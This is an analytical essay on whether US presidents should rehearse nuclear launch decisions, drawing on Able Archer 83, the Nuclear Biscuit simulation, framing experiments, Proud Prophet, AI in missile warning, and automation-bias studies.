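The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. A president could argue that deciding how to prepare for command is part of commanding. Congress could answer that a required exercise of a system it funds, with a waiver for wars and crises, leaves every actual decision to the president. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court might well decline to decide between them.

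Enforcement would be the bigger problem. The law already requires the president to send Congress a budget by the first Monday in February, and presidents often miss the date without penalty. A president who skipped a nuclear drill would probably face little more than written complaints. A statute also can't stop a president who resents the drill from attending and ignoring it.

The waiver's more awkward flaw is that it would excuse a president from practising during a crisis, when practice is most urgent. But a crisis is also when an adversary is most likely to mistake a drill for preparation to attack.

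On balance, the case for presidents practising is much stronger than the case for forcing them to. Congress could get some of the benefit by requiring Strategic Command to offer every new president a short exercise within a few months of inauguration, and to report whether the president accepted. Refusing would then be politically damaging, even though it would be legal. The offer should not wait for Global Thunder in late October, because by then a new president has been in charge of the weapons for nine months.

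### Able Archer 83

Fear of alarming an adversary has reportedly limited leaders' part in an exercise before. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff held Able Archer 83, a command post exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a European war. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that the original plan had included roles for Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger. McFarlane worried about how Moscow would interpret this, and the White House cut back the leaders' involvement. This account seems to rest largely on his memory.

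In response, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert and readied aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons. People who have studied the evidence disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

- CIA analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war.
- The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel with access to secret files, criticised that judgement in 1990. It thought the United States might have inadvertently put relations on a "hair trigger".
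- The historian Simon Miles, who worked with records from the Soviet bloc, argued in 2020 that Moscow watched the exercise closely but did not expect an attack.

The board's evidence shows that the Soviet military took unusual precautions. It is weaker evidence of what the political leaders believed, because a cautious commander might take them during any exercise that could hide an attack. Miles is probably right that Moscow was not about to strike first. But much of the top-level Soviet record is still closed, and forces on higher alert are more dangerous even if their leaders are fairly calm.

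Since the American leaders had mostly dropped out, the episode can't show what would have happened if they had stayed in. It is a good reason to keep a president out of a large exercise in Europe during a tense year, but a much weaker reason to keep one off a secure phone line in Washington. According to Hessoun, American bombers flew over Europe with Polish fighter escorts during Global Thunder in October 2019. Russia could detect those flights far more easily than a conference call.

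Secrecy also has risks. If Russian intelligence discovered that a president had quietly gone to a command centre to rehearse a nuclear order, it might find that more alarming than an exercise announced in advance. Strategic Command now announces Global Thunder and states that it is not a response to any country or event. The Russian state news site Vesti.ru repeated this assurance on 23 October 2026 in *Американские военные приступили к стратегическим учениям ядерной триады* ("The American military has begun strategic nuclear triad exercises"), though Russian commanders may not believe it. The best compromise might be to announce that presidents take part every four years, without giving dates or details.

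### Leaders who drill on camera

Vladimir Putin has often appeared on television supervising Russia's nuclear exercises, usually in October and by video link from the Kremlin. His commanders report to him, and crews launch missiles. On 19 February 2022, he oversaw one exercise with the president of Belarus beside him, five days before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

North Korean state media give Kim Jong Un an even more prominent part. In March 2023 they showed him with his young daughter at drills that simulated a nuclear counterattack. In April 2024 they reported that he had overseen units firing rockets to test a command system called the "nuclear trigger".

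In these broadcasts, the decision appears to have been made before the leader sits down. Nobody brings him an ambiguous warning or asks whether he would rather wait. The broadcasts are good evidence that Putin and Kim want to display resolve, but they give little reason to think that either man is practising judgement. Both may still learn something about the procedure, such as what the command post looks like and how the reports sound. They may also practise harder cases in private, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

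American exercises are also partly for show. U.S. Strategic Command (2025) said one purpose of Global Thunder 26 was to demonstrate its "lethal capabilities." But Russia and North Korea feature their leaders in the publicity for their exercises, while the United States features its bombers and not the president.

In Britain, each new prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Writing the letters makes new leaders think about retaliation in their first days in the job, with time to reflect, and their decision stays secret from both adversaries and planners. But it gives them no practice in judging a warning or running a conference call with many people.

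## Would practice change what a leader decides?

Practice would probably help a president handle the code card, the call and the vocabulary, but it is much less clear that it would change the decision. Most experiments on stress training don't settle this, because they measured how well people did tasks that had right answers. The closest evidence comes from studies of how untrained people choose in an imaginary nuclear crisis.

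### Fifteen minutes in the president's chair

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, created The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual reality simulation named after the president's code card. They based it on research that included interviews with former officials. In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) describes trying it in a Washington hotel.

It starts in the Oval Office. A siren sounds, and a military aide takes the player by a lift behind the wall to an underground situation room. A voice in the headset reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, most likely aimed at the US missile silos, and that about two million Americans would die. Meanwhile, a Secret Service officer is talking about helicopters, and the national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A general from Strategic Command appears on a screen and tells the player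 to watch a clock, which showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds when Borger saw it. The general warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the player has not decided by the time the clock reaches zero.

The aide then puts three options on the desk.

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strike on nuclear forces | Missile silos, major submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
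| Full-scale strike on nuclear forces | A wider set of nuclear targets | 10–25 million |
| Widest strike | Also the leadership and industries that sustain a war | 30–45 million |

All three options are nuclear strikes, but players can refuse them, as Borger did. He asked whether a cyber attack could have caused the warning, and his aides could not rule it out. He then ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons, to go ahead only after the first missiles had landed, confirming that the attack was real. An adviser suggested delegating launch authority to the vice president in case Borger was dead by then.

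He found it hard to think, though. He took a few minutes to remember that, as commander-in-chief, he could have the siren turned off, and he worried that he had missed something important in the noise. An aide asked how he would face the country if he failed to respond. He froze in the last few minutes.

The clock shows how long the silo missiles have left, but submarines could still retaliate after it reaches zero. A player who doesn't know this may think waiting means never responding. The time limit is fairly generous, because Blair's timetable leaves a president about seven minutes to deliberate.

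Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where Weiner and Kütt were visiting researchers, acknowledges funding from Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons and helped design the project. The designers therefore had some incentive to make the president's job look impossible, and Weiner described it to Borger as an "impossible job."

### How many people launched?

Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They ran one experiment and two sets of controlled observations, according to a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Kütt told Borger that most people picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond".

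The exact share is uncertain. According to press reports, 90 per cent of 79 participants, or about 71 people, chose a counter-strike. But Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the page for a podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share who launch at two-thirds, or about 53 of 79. The two figures may cover different groups, since many other people tried the simulation at demonstrations. They may also be based on different definitions of a launch. Borger's delayed order, for example, could count as a counter-strike but not as a launch on warning.

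No paper with the full results seems to have been published, although the Princeton project page expected them in 2024. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in a public archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) but delayed their release until 1 December 2025. Someone could now use them to check the count. Until someone does, the safest claim is that a clear majority launched.

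Weiner told Borger that participants wished they knew more or thought something was unclear, but felt pressure to decide anyway. She thought some chose an option just to get the experience over with. This may inflate the number of launches, because choosing a strike ends a simulation but would not end a war. But the players knew they were safe, and real fear might strengthen the urge to act.

Weiner also told Riles that people in a crisis fall back on familiar language and institutional habits, which lead them to protect military assets before human lives. In a 2025 lecture reported by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, she argued that decision makers rely mainly on emotion and intuition and may form their preferences on the spot. If she is right, how advisers present the choice could greatly affect what a leader decides.

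### Putting "do not launch" on the list

Weiner tested part of this idea in a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some people chose between nuclear strikes with different death tolls. Others also had an explicit option not to launch, and more of them declined. According to Weiner, those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

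She concluded that these people had wanted to hold back but lacked the presence of mind to reject the whole list. Another possibility is that some thought refusing was against the rules, since survey respondents usually assume they have to pick one of the answers. A president is free to refuse, but could easily make the same assumption when a general presents three options and a deadline.

Scientific American gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose not to launch when they see that option, and that most choose some form of retaliation when they don't. In early 2026 the three still listed Weiner's paper on the subject, which Slovic co-wrote, as an unpublished manuscript.

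Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) report more detailed figures for a related effect in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. They surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran in which the United States would win but lose some troops. Participants first chose between continuing the ground war and launching a nuclear strike. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other read that it would kill two million. Later, both groups chose again from a list that contained the ground war and both strikes.

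| Strike offered first | Chose it over the ground war | Chose either strike when both were on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Part of the increase in the second row is unsurprising, because some people will accept 100,000 deaths but not two million. The last column is more interesting because both groups had the same three options by then, yet support for a nuclear strike differed by about eight percentage points. The groups differed mainly in which strike they had seen first. With more than 1,200 people in each group, the gap in support is very unlikely to be due to chance. People who had started with two million deaths seem to have seen 100,000 as an improvement, and one called it "kind of like a bargain".

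Scientific American reported earlier results from this project as an example of the decoy effect, in which a bad option makes a similar but better one look attractive. The interpretation in the published paper is more cautious. Adding the deadlier strike barely changed total support for a strike among people who had first seen the smaller one, partly because some of them rejected both strikes and switched back to the ground war.

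These participants were members of the public with no deadline, and nobody had fired nuclear missiles at their country. Their choice was closer to a decision in a regional war than to one made during a half-hour alert. So the survey can't predict how often presidents would launch, but it shows that the order of the options can affect the choice.

### A page about waiting

Whoever writes the decision handbook chooses which strikes to list, in what order, and whether to include waiting. After Carter complained in 1977, planners worked on a simpler presentation of three responses. A short list is easier to use under stress, but it makes the planners' omissions matter more.

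Weiner wants advisers to give the option of not launching "equal visual and audio support". Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente would list "do not launch", "pause and verify" and non-nuclear responses on the same page as the strike options, in the same format.

Waiting also takes preparation. Borger had to think about confirming the attack and about who could give the order if he died. A page on waiting could list when the next radar report is due, which forces would survive, and how to transfer authority. A planner could object that every president knows waiting is possible and that a crowded page wastes time, but these details would be more useful than the words "do not launch" alone, and they would give the president something to do while waiting.

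Exercises need the same attention. National Security Archive documents show that in May 1981, more than nine months before William Rogers played the president in Ivy League 82, the Joint Staff wrote that the United States would respond to the simulated attack with options from its war plan. The planners had a practical reason, because one purpose of the exercise was to practise carrying out the plan, which staff can't do if the president decides to wait.

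This gives any large exercise a bias towards launching. Organisers could avoid it by letting the leader decide freely and then sending everyone else a scripted order, whatever the leader chose. They would need to tell the leader beforehand, because otherwise a president who chose to wait and then saw the launch go ahead would learn that the choice made no difference.

What players learn also depends on how an exercise ends. The Nuclear Biscuit stops when the aide displays the launch codes, so players never find out whether the attack was real. That ending suits a study of how people choose, but in training it would make players more familiar with the three strike options without showing them when waiting would have been right.

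### Proud Prophet

Senior officials saw where their choices might lead in Proud Prophet, a Cold War game held at the National Defense University in Washington in June 1983. The Hoover Institution lists the State Department, the CIA and teams from many of the major military commands among the participants. The organisers included issues that interested Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary.

Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, were among the lead players. In the best-known account, by Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who studies nuclear strategy, the two men followed standard US crisis policies, the conflict with the Soviet Union escalated, and their actions set off a major nuclear war. Half a billion people in the game died in the first exchanges, and at least as many more would have died from radiation and starvation.

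Bracken argues that the result chastened the Reagan administration and made its thinking and rhetoric about nuclear war more moderate. If so, this is the best example of a rehearsal that led officials towards restraint. They apparently learned restraint from the game's outcome, since they escalated while playing. Neither Ivory Item nor Ivy League 82 seems to have offered such feedback.

The evidence for this influence is weak. Censors have removed most of the official report, and nobody outside government knows whether Weinberger ever briefed Reagan on the game. Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons for years. The war scare later in 1983 and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 also help explain why US policy softened. Proud Prophet may have reinforced a change that would have happened anyway.

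The death toll also depended on what the organisers assumed about escalation. A game with different assumptions could have ended in a ceasefire and led the same officials to conclude that limited nuclear strikes work. Players learn from the outcome whether or not it is realistic.

### Composure or habit?

People who think rehearsal would encourage restraint can cite Borger's experience with the siren. On a second attempt, he would presumably have turned it off at once and heard more of the briefing. If some players launch just to end an unbearable experience, people who have been through it before may find it easier to bear. The experiments on pressure training give this some support, since people learned to keep working while anxious.

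Practice would also let a president think about the trade-off in advance. Suppose the country would lose its silo missiles if it waited, but could still retaliate with submarines. Call the harm of losing those missiles *G*, the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm *C*, and the chance that the attack is real *q*. Launching early makes sense only if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, so *q* must be greater than *C*/(*C* + *G*). If a mistaken war would be 100 times as bad as losing the missiles, the president should be more than 99 per cent sure before launching. If it would be ten times as bad, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

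The ratios are invented, and a real decision would involve much more. But a president who had done this calculation calmly in advance would know that the most important question on the call is how likely the warning is to be wrong, and that "high confidence" may not be enough.

The fear that rehearsal would make launching routine is equally plausible. Training makes people better at the task they practise, so a president who practises choosing one of three strikes before a clock runs out will probably choose faster and more calmly, and may be less likely to ask whether to strike at all. Overlearning can have this effect, and Blair's account of officers pressing the president for quick authorisation in exercises suggests that the worry is realistic.

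Some calls for more practice assume that the president will launch. A letter to The Washington Times in November 2025 complained that no president rehearses the critical moment, and described the protocol as launching the arsenal before incoming missiles can destroy it. But US policy also allows a president to wait, and an exercise based on the letter's description would leave out that option.

None of the studies can settle this argument, because they show how untrained people choose when they first face a nuclear crisis. None compared trained and untrained people making the same decision. Even comparing the Princeton students with the Washington professionals would mostly show the effect of expertise rather than practice. A high launch rate among beginners is consistent with both views, since practice could lower or raise it.

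The content of the practice probably matters more than the amount. Composure helps a president carry out what he or she has learned, and the surveys suggest that people's choices depend quite heavily on the options they are given. Rehearsal is therefore more likely to encourage restraint if waiting is a prepared option, if some of the simulated attacks turn out to be false alarms, and if the leader sees the consequences of each choice. Exercises designed mainly to test whether an order gets through could easily discourage it.

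Training for restraint could also weaken deterrence. If Russia believed that American presidents trained only to wait, it might think it could destroy the silo missiles on the ground. The submarines would still make such an attack extremely dangerous for Russia, so the loss of deterrence is probably small. But it is a reason for presidents to practise both launching and waiting, and to keep their own preference secret.

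## What would AI change in the task that people must practise?

A president can choose sensibly between launching and waiting only if the evidence presented on the call is sound. AI could soon shape that evidence, and perhaps the list of options too. Crews and leaders who have practised only with today's displays and briefings would then face a partly different task.

### What is in use and what is only proposed

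*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing US warning systems as semi-automated. Software helps to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Such software does not have to be AI, because a program can follow fixed rules without learning from examples.

The most detailed official sign of what may come next is a request to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which closed to bids in September 2026, DIU asked for AI software to combine radar data, satellite images, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the screen within five seconds, and ideally two. Alerts should carry a confidence score, and users should be able to see the reasoning and where the data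 came from. The request shows only what the Pentagon wants, and it doesn't mention nuclear warning, but the software's job would be close to what a missile warning crew does.

AI that summarises intelligence or drafts options is more speculative. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warned that text from language models US agencies were testing could end up, sometimes unlabelled, in assessments that nuclear planners use. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

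| Function | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking launches | Semi-automated systems, with people interpreting the results | In use, not necessarily with AI |
| Removing false missile tracks | Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude | In development in 2024 |
| Merging sensor data and intelligence, with a confidence score | DIU's request to companies | Sought in 2026 |
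| Matching a launch's heat signature to past launches, or spotting a faulty sensor | Ideas from policy institutes that Agahi collected | Proposed |
| Summarising intelligence and drafting options | Warnings from analysts such as Shanahan | Conjecture |

It is hard to tell how far any of this has reached into the nuclear command system. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into it. That seems too strong. Six months earlier General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had told senators of opportunities to move towards adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, quotes the passage. (Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, is not the Peter Hayes who analysed the testing instruction.)

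In August 2026, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, included AI and autonomous systems in his account of the Pentagon's modernisation work, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. A month later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the integration as under way without matching safeguards. The intention to use AI looks fairly clear, but the extent of its use isn't public, and none of these accounts identifies an AI system that now classifies missiles for a nuclear alert or briefs the president.

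AI tools outside the nuclear system could also influence an alert. The US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against trusting AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. If a regional war turned nuclear, some of the reports reaching the president would probably come from tools like these, and Shanahan worries that leaders may not know it.

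### Which decisions people have promised to keep

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise three nuclear safeguards: the working of the weapons, the validation of orders, and "requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions (Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the sentence in full). In AGORA, a database of AI laws, the section has the heading "Sense of Congress", a form that normally states a view without creating an enforceable duty. The section also concentrates on the last steps between warning and launch, so it clearly covers a launch crew's code check but not a warning crew's judgement.

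Cotton made the senators a broader promise, that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" in the important steps that inform a president's nuclear decision, as well as in carrying it out. Those steps should include the warning crew's report and the general's briefing. In the same statement he promised to use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions. The two promises could conflict if faster decisions leave the human no time to check.

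What people must practise depends largely on what the person in the loop does. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, being "in the loop" has historically meant verifying and analysing information from the warning and command systems, dealing with technical problems, and deciding whether to launch. An officer who clicks "accept" on a classification without looking at the sensor data is in the loop in a much weaker sense.

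Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words (Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024)). Their statement doesn't limit how much of the evidence for that decision a machine may prepare.

After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all major operations, but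 weaker because humans can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. AsiaOne's report attributes the agreement only to Bessent and cites no written text.

A Senate bill would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to execute a nuclear launch (Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*). If it passed, it would turn a policy into a ban, but the ban would cover the launch and not the warning. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that the gravest risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions. If he is right, a government could keep its promises not to let AI execute a launch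 and still change the job that crews and leaders have trained for.

### Warning crews would check the machine as well as the sky

A warning crew now judges whether the sensors show an attack. With an AI classifier, the crew would also have to judge whether to believe the software, still within about three minutes on Blair's timetable. If the classifier displayed its result within two seconds, the crew could have more of that time for checking, unless commanders came to expect the report sooner.

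The software might help crews recognise false warnings. In June 1980 a faulty chip put random numbers of missiles on the screens, and a program that looks for odd readings could probably have flagged them at once. November 1979 is a harder case, because the false data came from a realistic simulation of a Soviet attack. A program that compared the display with known attack patterns might have found an excellent match, while one that read the satellites and radars directly would have found no attack. Officers discovered the error by checking those sensors. Crews therefore need to know which data the software is reading, and they have to practise checking the sensors without it.

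Crews would also need to learn what a confidence score means. In 1979 Odom heard NORAD report high confidence, which probably meant only that the radar was working. A score from AI software could mean more things. The software could report 99 per cent confidence that an object is a missile with no basis for a judgement about whether it is an attack, since that depends on politics as well as physics. Agahi likewise distinguishes detecting a launch from recognising a threat.

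Even a score for "attack" can mislead. The invented sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. If engineers trained the software on examples that were half attacks, it could give a score of 99.9 per cent to an alarm that has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real on an ordinary night. Engineers can correct for this only if they know how likely an attack is, and nobody does. They could instead show how many times more likely the alarm is if there is an attack than if there isn't, which here is 0.99/0.001, or 990. The crew would then have to combine that figure with what it knows about the world that night, which few people do well without practice.

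Merging the data could also weaken the rule of dual phenomenology, because a single flaw in a model that interprets both satellite and radar data could produce two false confirmations. If the crew sees only the merged score, it can't tell whether the score reflects agreement between two sensors or high confidence in the data from one. DIU's demand that users see where the data came from would help if crews practise checking the sources.

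### A president would get a cleaner briefing with less in it

In the 1977 exercise, Carter had to deal with too many voices, and in the 1982 exercise, the surrogate president had to deal with too many reports. Chambers and colleagues recommended better tools for showing a president the critical information in a nuclear crisis. An AI summary could be one such tool.

A reader can't see what a summary leaves out. In November 1979, a summary could have truthfully reported that the display showed 1,400 missiles and omitted that no radar had detected any. Human briefers omit things too, but a general on the line can answer questions about what was left out, and may sound doubtful while answering. Chambers and colleagues wanted any display to complement the voice call, which seems right for this reason.

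The president's task would therefore shift from understanding a confusing briefing to questioning a clear one. Presidents may find it harder to remember to do this, because they may not notice that a clear briefing leaves something out. They could practise a few standard questions, such as what the sensors showed before any software processed the data and which evidence contradicts the assessment. Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, so that the president at least knows when to ask these questions.

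AI that drafted options would change the task more. A president can learn a fixed menu of strikes in advance, but if software could build large new strikes quickly, the president might have to choose among options he or she had never seen. The surveys by Slovic, Peterson and colleagues suggest that the order of the options can affect the choice, so whoever set up the software would influence the decision, perhaps without meaning to. This is conjecture, since no public document describes such a system in a president's briefing. An exercise could still include one unfamiliar option, whether a person or software drafted it.

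Shanahan also warns that an adversary could use faked audio or video of leaders to distort a crisis. Impersonating someone on a secure line would be difficult, but faked statements circulating elsewhere could bias the intelligence presented on the call. Advisers could practise asking whether anyone has confirmed a dramatic statement with the person who supposedly made it.

### Launch crews would notice little

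The launch crew's work would probably change least, because US policy protects both the validation of orders and the human action. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) names predictive maintenance as an area where AI could make nuclear forces more efficient, so crews might see different fault reports. Crews already rely strictly on the codes, and faked voices would be a reason to do so even more strictly.

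Their existing drills should therefore stay useful. Practice is most likely to become outdated for the warning crews, who need judgement most, and for the leaders, who practise least.

### When an update undoes the practice

People who work with a machine for long enough learn when to distrust it, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier mislabels 20 of every 1,000 harmless launches as attacks, nearly always for a reason the crew has learned to recognise. The crew catches 18 of these errors and passes on two. Engineers then release a version that mislabels only ten, but for a new reason, and the crew catches two of them. Eight false reports now get through instead of two, even though the software makes half as many errors.

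The crew would learn the new pattern slowly. If each training session contains 20 harmless launches, this version will make one mistake every five sessions on average, so a crew that trains every three weeks would wait about 15 weeks to see one. If engineers updated the software every quarter, the crew would see fewer than one mistake per version on average, unless instructors deliberately chose cases that the software gets wrong.

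DIU's request favours companies that can automate the retraining and release of their models. DIU complains that existing tools struggle to keep up with changing threats, and an old model might misread a new missile, so freezing the software for years would be a mistake. Releasing updates in batches, each with a short course on what has changed, would be a reasonable compromise, with exceptions for urgent repairs.

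Strategic Command's testing instruction requires the armed services to report any change to command and control procedures and how it affects the mission, according to Hayes. The command could treat a new version of an AI model as such a change. When the Space Force upgraded its warning software between Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024, it also wrote new training scenarios.

### Simulating a machine that is wrong

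A launch crew's simulator has to reproduce every known signal from the weapon system. But nobody could list everything a simulator would have to reproduce for a learned classifier, because the classifier's makers don't know all the ways it can fail.

Instructors could script the AI's failures, but they would tend to choose mistakes that a person would think of. Running the real model inside the simulator could avoid this problem, and it would keep the simulator current when the model is updated. But DIU is also interested in models that use synthetic data. If engineers train the model on the same kind of artificial data that the simulator produces, it may perform almost perfectly in drills and worse in real operations. Crews would then learn to trust it because of drill results that overstate its real performance.

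Recordings of real events avoid much of this. Crews at Buckley already train on them. After each update, engineers could replay the archive through the old and new versions, pick out the events where their results differ, and give those to the crews first. Crews would also see new kinds of mistakes sooner.

Replays can't show that a model is safe, though. Officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless signals in the 18 months to June 1980. If a model classified that many recordings without one error, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200, at 95 per cent confidence. At the pace of 1979 and 1980, that rate would mean a false report of an attack roughly every six months. No archive contains a real nuclear attack on the United States, so it is even harder to test whether a model would miss one.

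The existing system isn't transparent either. Hayes quotes General John Hyten, who headed Strategic Command in 2019, telling Congress that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force but "can't effectively explain" why the system was so reliable. That is tolerable for a communications link, because people notice when it fails, but a wrong classification looks just like a right one.

### Exercises with an AI adviser

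Testing the software would not test the people who use it. DIU asks companies for evidence of their software's speed and accuracy compared with existing systems, and of stable performance when data arrive in bursts. DIU's requirements do not include a measure of whether operators notice a wrong alert.

An exercise could test whether teams notice what an AI adviser leaves out. Organisers could give similar teams the same scenario, some with raw reports and some with an AI summary that omits one important fact, such as a silent radar. They could then record how many teams asked about the radar, how long they took to ask, and whether the omission changed their advice to the president. Comparing only how quickly the teams decided would favour the summary even if it misled them.

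Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Errors may come from several AI tools interacting, including some outside the nuclear system, and an exercise with one adviser in one room would miss those errors. Such an exercise could still show whether a leader thinks to ask what the summary left out.

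## Can practice teach people to catch a wrong machine under time pressure?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking the evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a machine's false alarm or bad recommendation, for example when a warning crew reports an attack because software misclassified a space launch. They make an omission error when they miss something, such as a real missile, because the machine did not flag it.

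*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew simple simulated flights. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges never were. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times.

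Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But people can do well on average and respond poorly on the few occasions when the aid fails, and in nuclear warning those occasions could matter more than all the others.

### Warning people about the machine, or letting it fool them

Skitka then tried to reduce the errors in a study of 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's recommendations, some that they had to, and some learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation.

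Only the lesson about the bias made a clear difference. Students who received it made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, a reduction of about a third. The lesson did not reduce omission errors. The "Verify" prompt had no effect on either kind of error, and neither did a second crew member.

People may make commission errors because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look at it and trust the machine more. In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. They read how reliable each source was, and mostly followed the more reliable one. This suggests that people can weigh a machine against a gauge sensibly when they are shown both, and that they usually make commission errors because they don't look at the other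 evidence.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots perform airline-type cockpit tasks in a simulator. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there, so instructors who debrief a crew should replay what was on the screen rather than rely on what the crew recalls.

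In the most encouraging experiment, some trainees experienced the machine's failures. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers first taught all the students to find faults by hand and told them that the aid could fail. The aid then missed two of the ten training faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other.

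In the test that followed, the aid worked for nine faults and then missed the tenth. That fault was overlooked by 80 per cent of the students who had only heard about failures, and by 18 per cent of those who had met failures in training. The groups were small (the percentages match eight people out of ten and two out of eleven), but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had met failures also looked up more information while the aid was silent, about 19 items a minute against 14.

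When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the difference between the groups almost disappeared, because the second group had learned the same lesson from one real failure. A crew in a nuclear alert might not get a second chance, so it needs to have experienced such a failure in training.

The benefit was also narrow. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to distrust the aid when it was silent, but not when it gave a diagnosis. In a 2006 experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees practised with false diagnoses instead. They later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no extra checking when it was silent. Both results fit Thorndike's theory of identical elements.

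About a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong. So crews have to practise both finding the readings and deciding what to conclude when they contradict the software.

### Knowing the job, and knowing about AI

Modern AI gives more fluent and detailed advice than the aids in these experiments, but people still follow it when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. According to NEJM Clinician, physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions were error-free.

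Twenty hours of training therefore did not make physicians immune. But the trial can't show that the course was useless, because it had no comparison group of untrained physicians, who might have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions work suggesting that doctors may gain more from AI support when they also get this kind of training.

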